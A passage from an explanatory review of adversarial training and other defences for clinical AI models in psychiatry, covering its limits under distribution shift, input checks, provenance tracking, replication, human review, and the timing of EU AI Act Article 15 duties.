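Khan and colleagues used adversarial training to reduce overfitting, not to defend against attacks, and report no results on altered tweets. The gains are small, with RoBERTa's total gain amounting to roughly 20 more tweets classified correctly out of about 3,150 in the test set. The comparison may also favour the new method, because the team tried 120 combinations of settings for its full version but only three for ordinary training. The paper's formula for the altered examples has a minus sign that, taken literally, would make them easier to classify instead of harder, but this is probably a misprint.

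*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), a review, describes a study of epileptic seizures in which adversarial training improved both accuracy and resistance to attack. In another study, even a very simple form of adversarial training made networks more resistant on 42 time-series datasets, some of them heart recordings. But according to the review, adversarial training may lower accuracy on clean data.

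Adversarial training can reduce accuracy. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* examines models that predict brain activity from the picture a person is looking at. Adversarial training made them more resistant to altered pictures but worse at predicting brain activity. *Enhancing EEG Signal Classifier Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* identifies overfitting to the altered examples as another way a model can lose accuracy.

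These results don't conflict. With little training data, the benefit of less overfitting can outweigh the loss of useful detail, but it may not with more data or a larger ε. Psychiatric datasets are often small, so a modest gain in clean accuracy is plausible. Clean accuracy doesn't measure protection against attacks, so a developer who wants that protection still has to measure accuracy under attack.

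### What the training leaves unprotected

A model trained against changes of up to 0.05 standard deviations has no particular protection against changes of 0.2 standard deviations or other kinds of change. For instance, Khan and colleagues' models might still fail on a tweet with a word replaced by a synonym. Training on tiny changes to a sound wave also wouldn't help if a patient had a friend speak in their place.

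The method also assumes that every input within the limit should have the same label. This is reasonable for inaudible changes to a recording, but training a model to ignore a missing "not" in a text would make it less accurate.

We have little reason to expect adversarial training to help much at a new clinic either. In the earlier example of a scan corrected by ComBat, the scanner shifted one measure by 0.9 standard deviations, 18 times the largest change in the brain-tumour test. A limit ε large enough to cover this shift would also cover many of the real differences between depressed and healthy people. Adversarial training also can't correct concept shift, because it keeps each input's original label.

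Evidence from text models also suggests that accuracy and resistance to attacks are separate goals. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) describes ways of varying the training texts that made models more accurate at classifying sentiment but no more resistant to three attacks. The correlation between accuracy and resistance was −0.28.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* cites work by Ni and colleagues, who used adversarial examples to improve how well EEG models transferred to new people and new mental states. This transfer is easier because people recorded with the same equipment differ less than clinics do. A developer could find out whether adversarial training helps a given model transfer to a new clinic by training it with and without adversarial examples and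 testing both versions on data from a clinic left out of training.

### Checks, records and people

Other defences are better suited to the more likely threats. Software can check that a recording has a normal length and volume and that the voice matches the patient's earlier calls. Asking the patient to read out a new random sentence makes it harder to submit an old recording. These checks work against crude substitution but would miss an attack that keeps every feature within its normal range.

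Software can also transform the input slightly, for example by smoothing it, before the model receives it. This may disrupt a finely tuned change, but Rosenblatt and colleagues doubt it would help much against someone who can alter the whole dataset.

For research data, they suggest provenance tracking, which records where each file came from and every later change to it. If a scanner calculated a digital fingerprint of each scan as it was made, anyone could later check whether the file had changed. Tracking fails if someone manipulates the data before the record starts, which could happen when that person also collects the data.

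Replication on independent data is the better defence. The 99% accuracy on the altered dataset comes from a pattern that the researchers added, which other people's scans don't contain, so a model trained on that dataset should do little better than chance elsewhere. A low score on new data stops a clinic from relying on the false result, though it doesn't prove fraud, since models trained on unaltered data often fail on new data too. The new data must come from someone with no stake in the outcome.

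Human review helps if the reviewer has information that the attacker could not alter. A clinician who interviews the patient can overrule a model misled by an altered recording, but a clinician who sees only a table of 35,778 connectivity values can't. Review is weaker against a patient who is hiding distress, because someone who can sound cheerful in a phone recording may also do so with a doctor. The remedy is to give people less reason to pretend, for example by keeping screening results from their employers.

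### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must cope as far as possible with errors and faults, and resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance. The article lists poisoned training data, tampering with pretrained components and adversarial examples among these attacks. Where appropriate, the systems must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to them.

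The article does not require adversarial training or a minimum score under attack. A company that sells a depression model could therefore argue that checking the caller's identity helps its patients more than training the model against inaudible noise. This is probably true for most such products.

These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so Article 15 would apply to a falsified brain-scan dataset only once a company used it to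 build a product.
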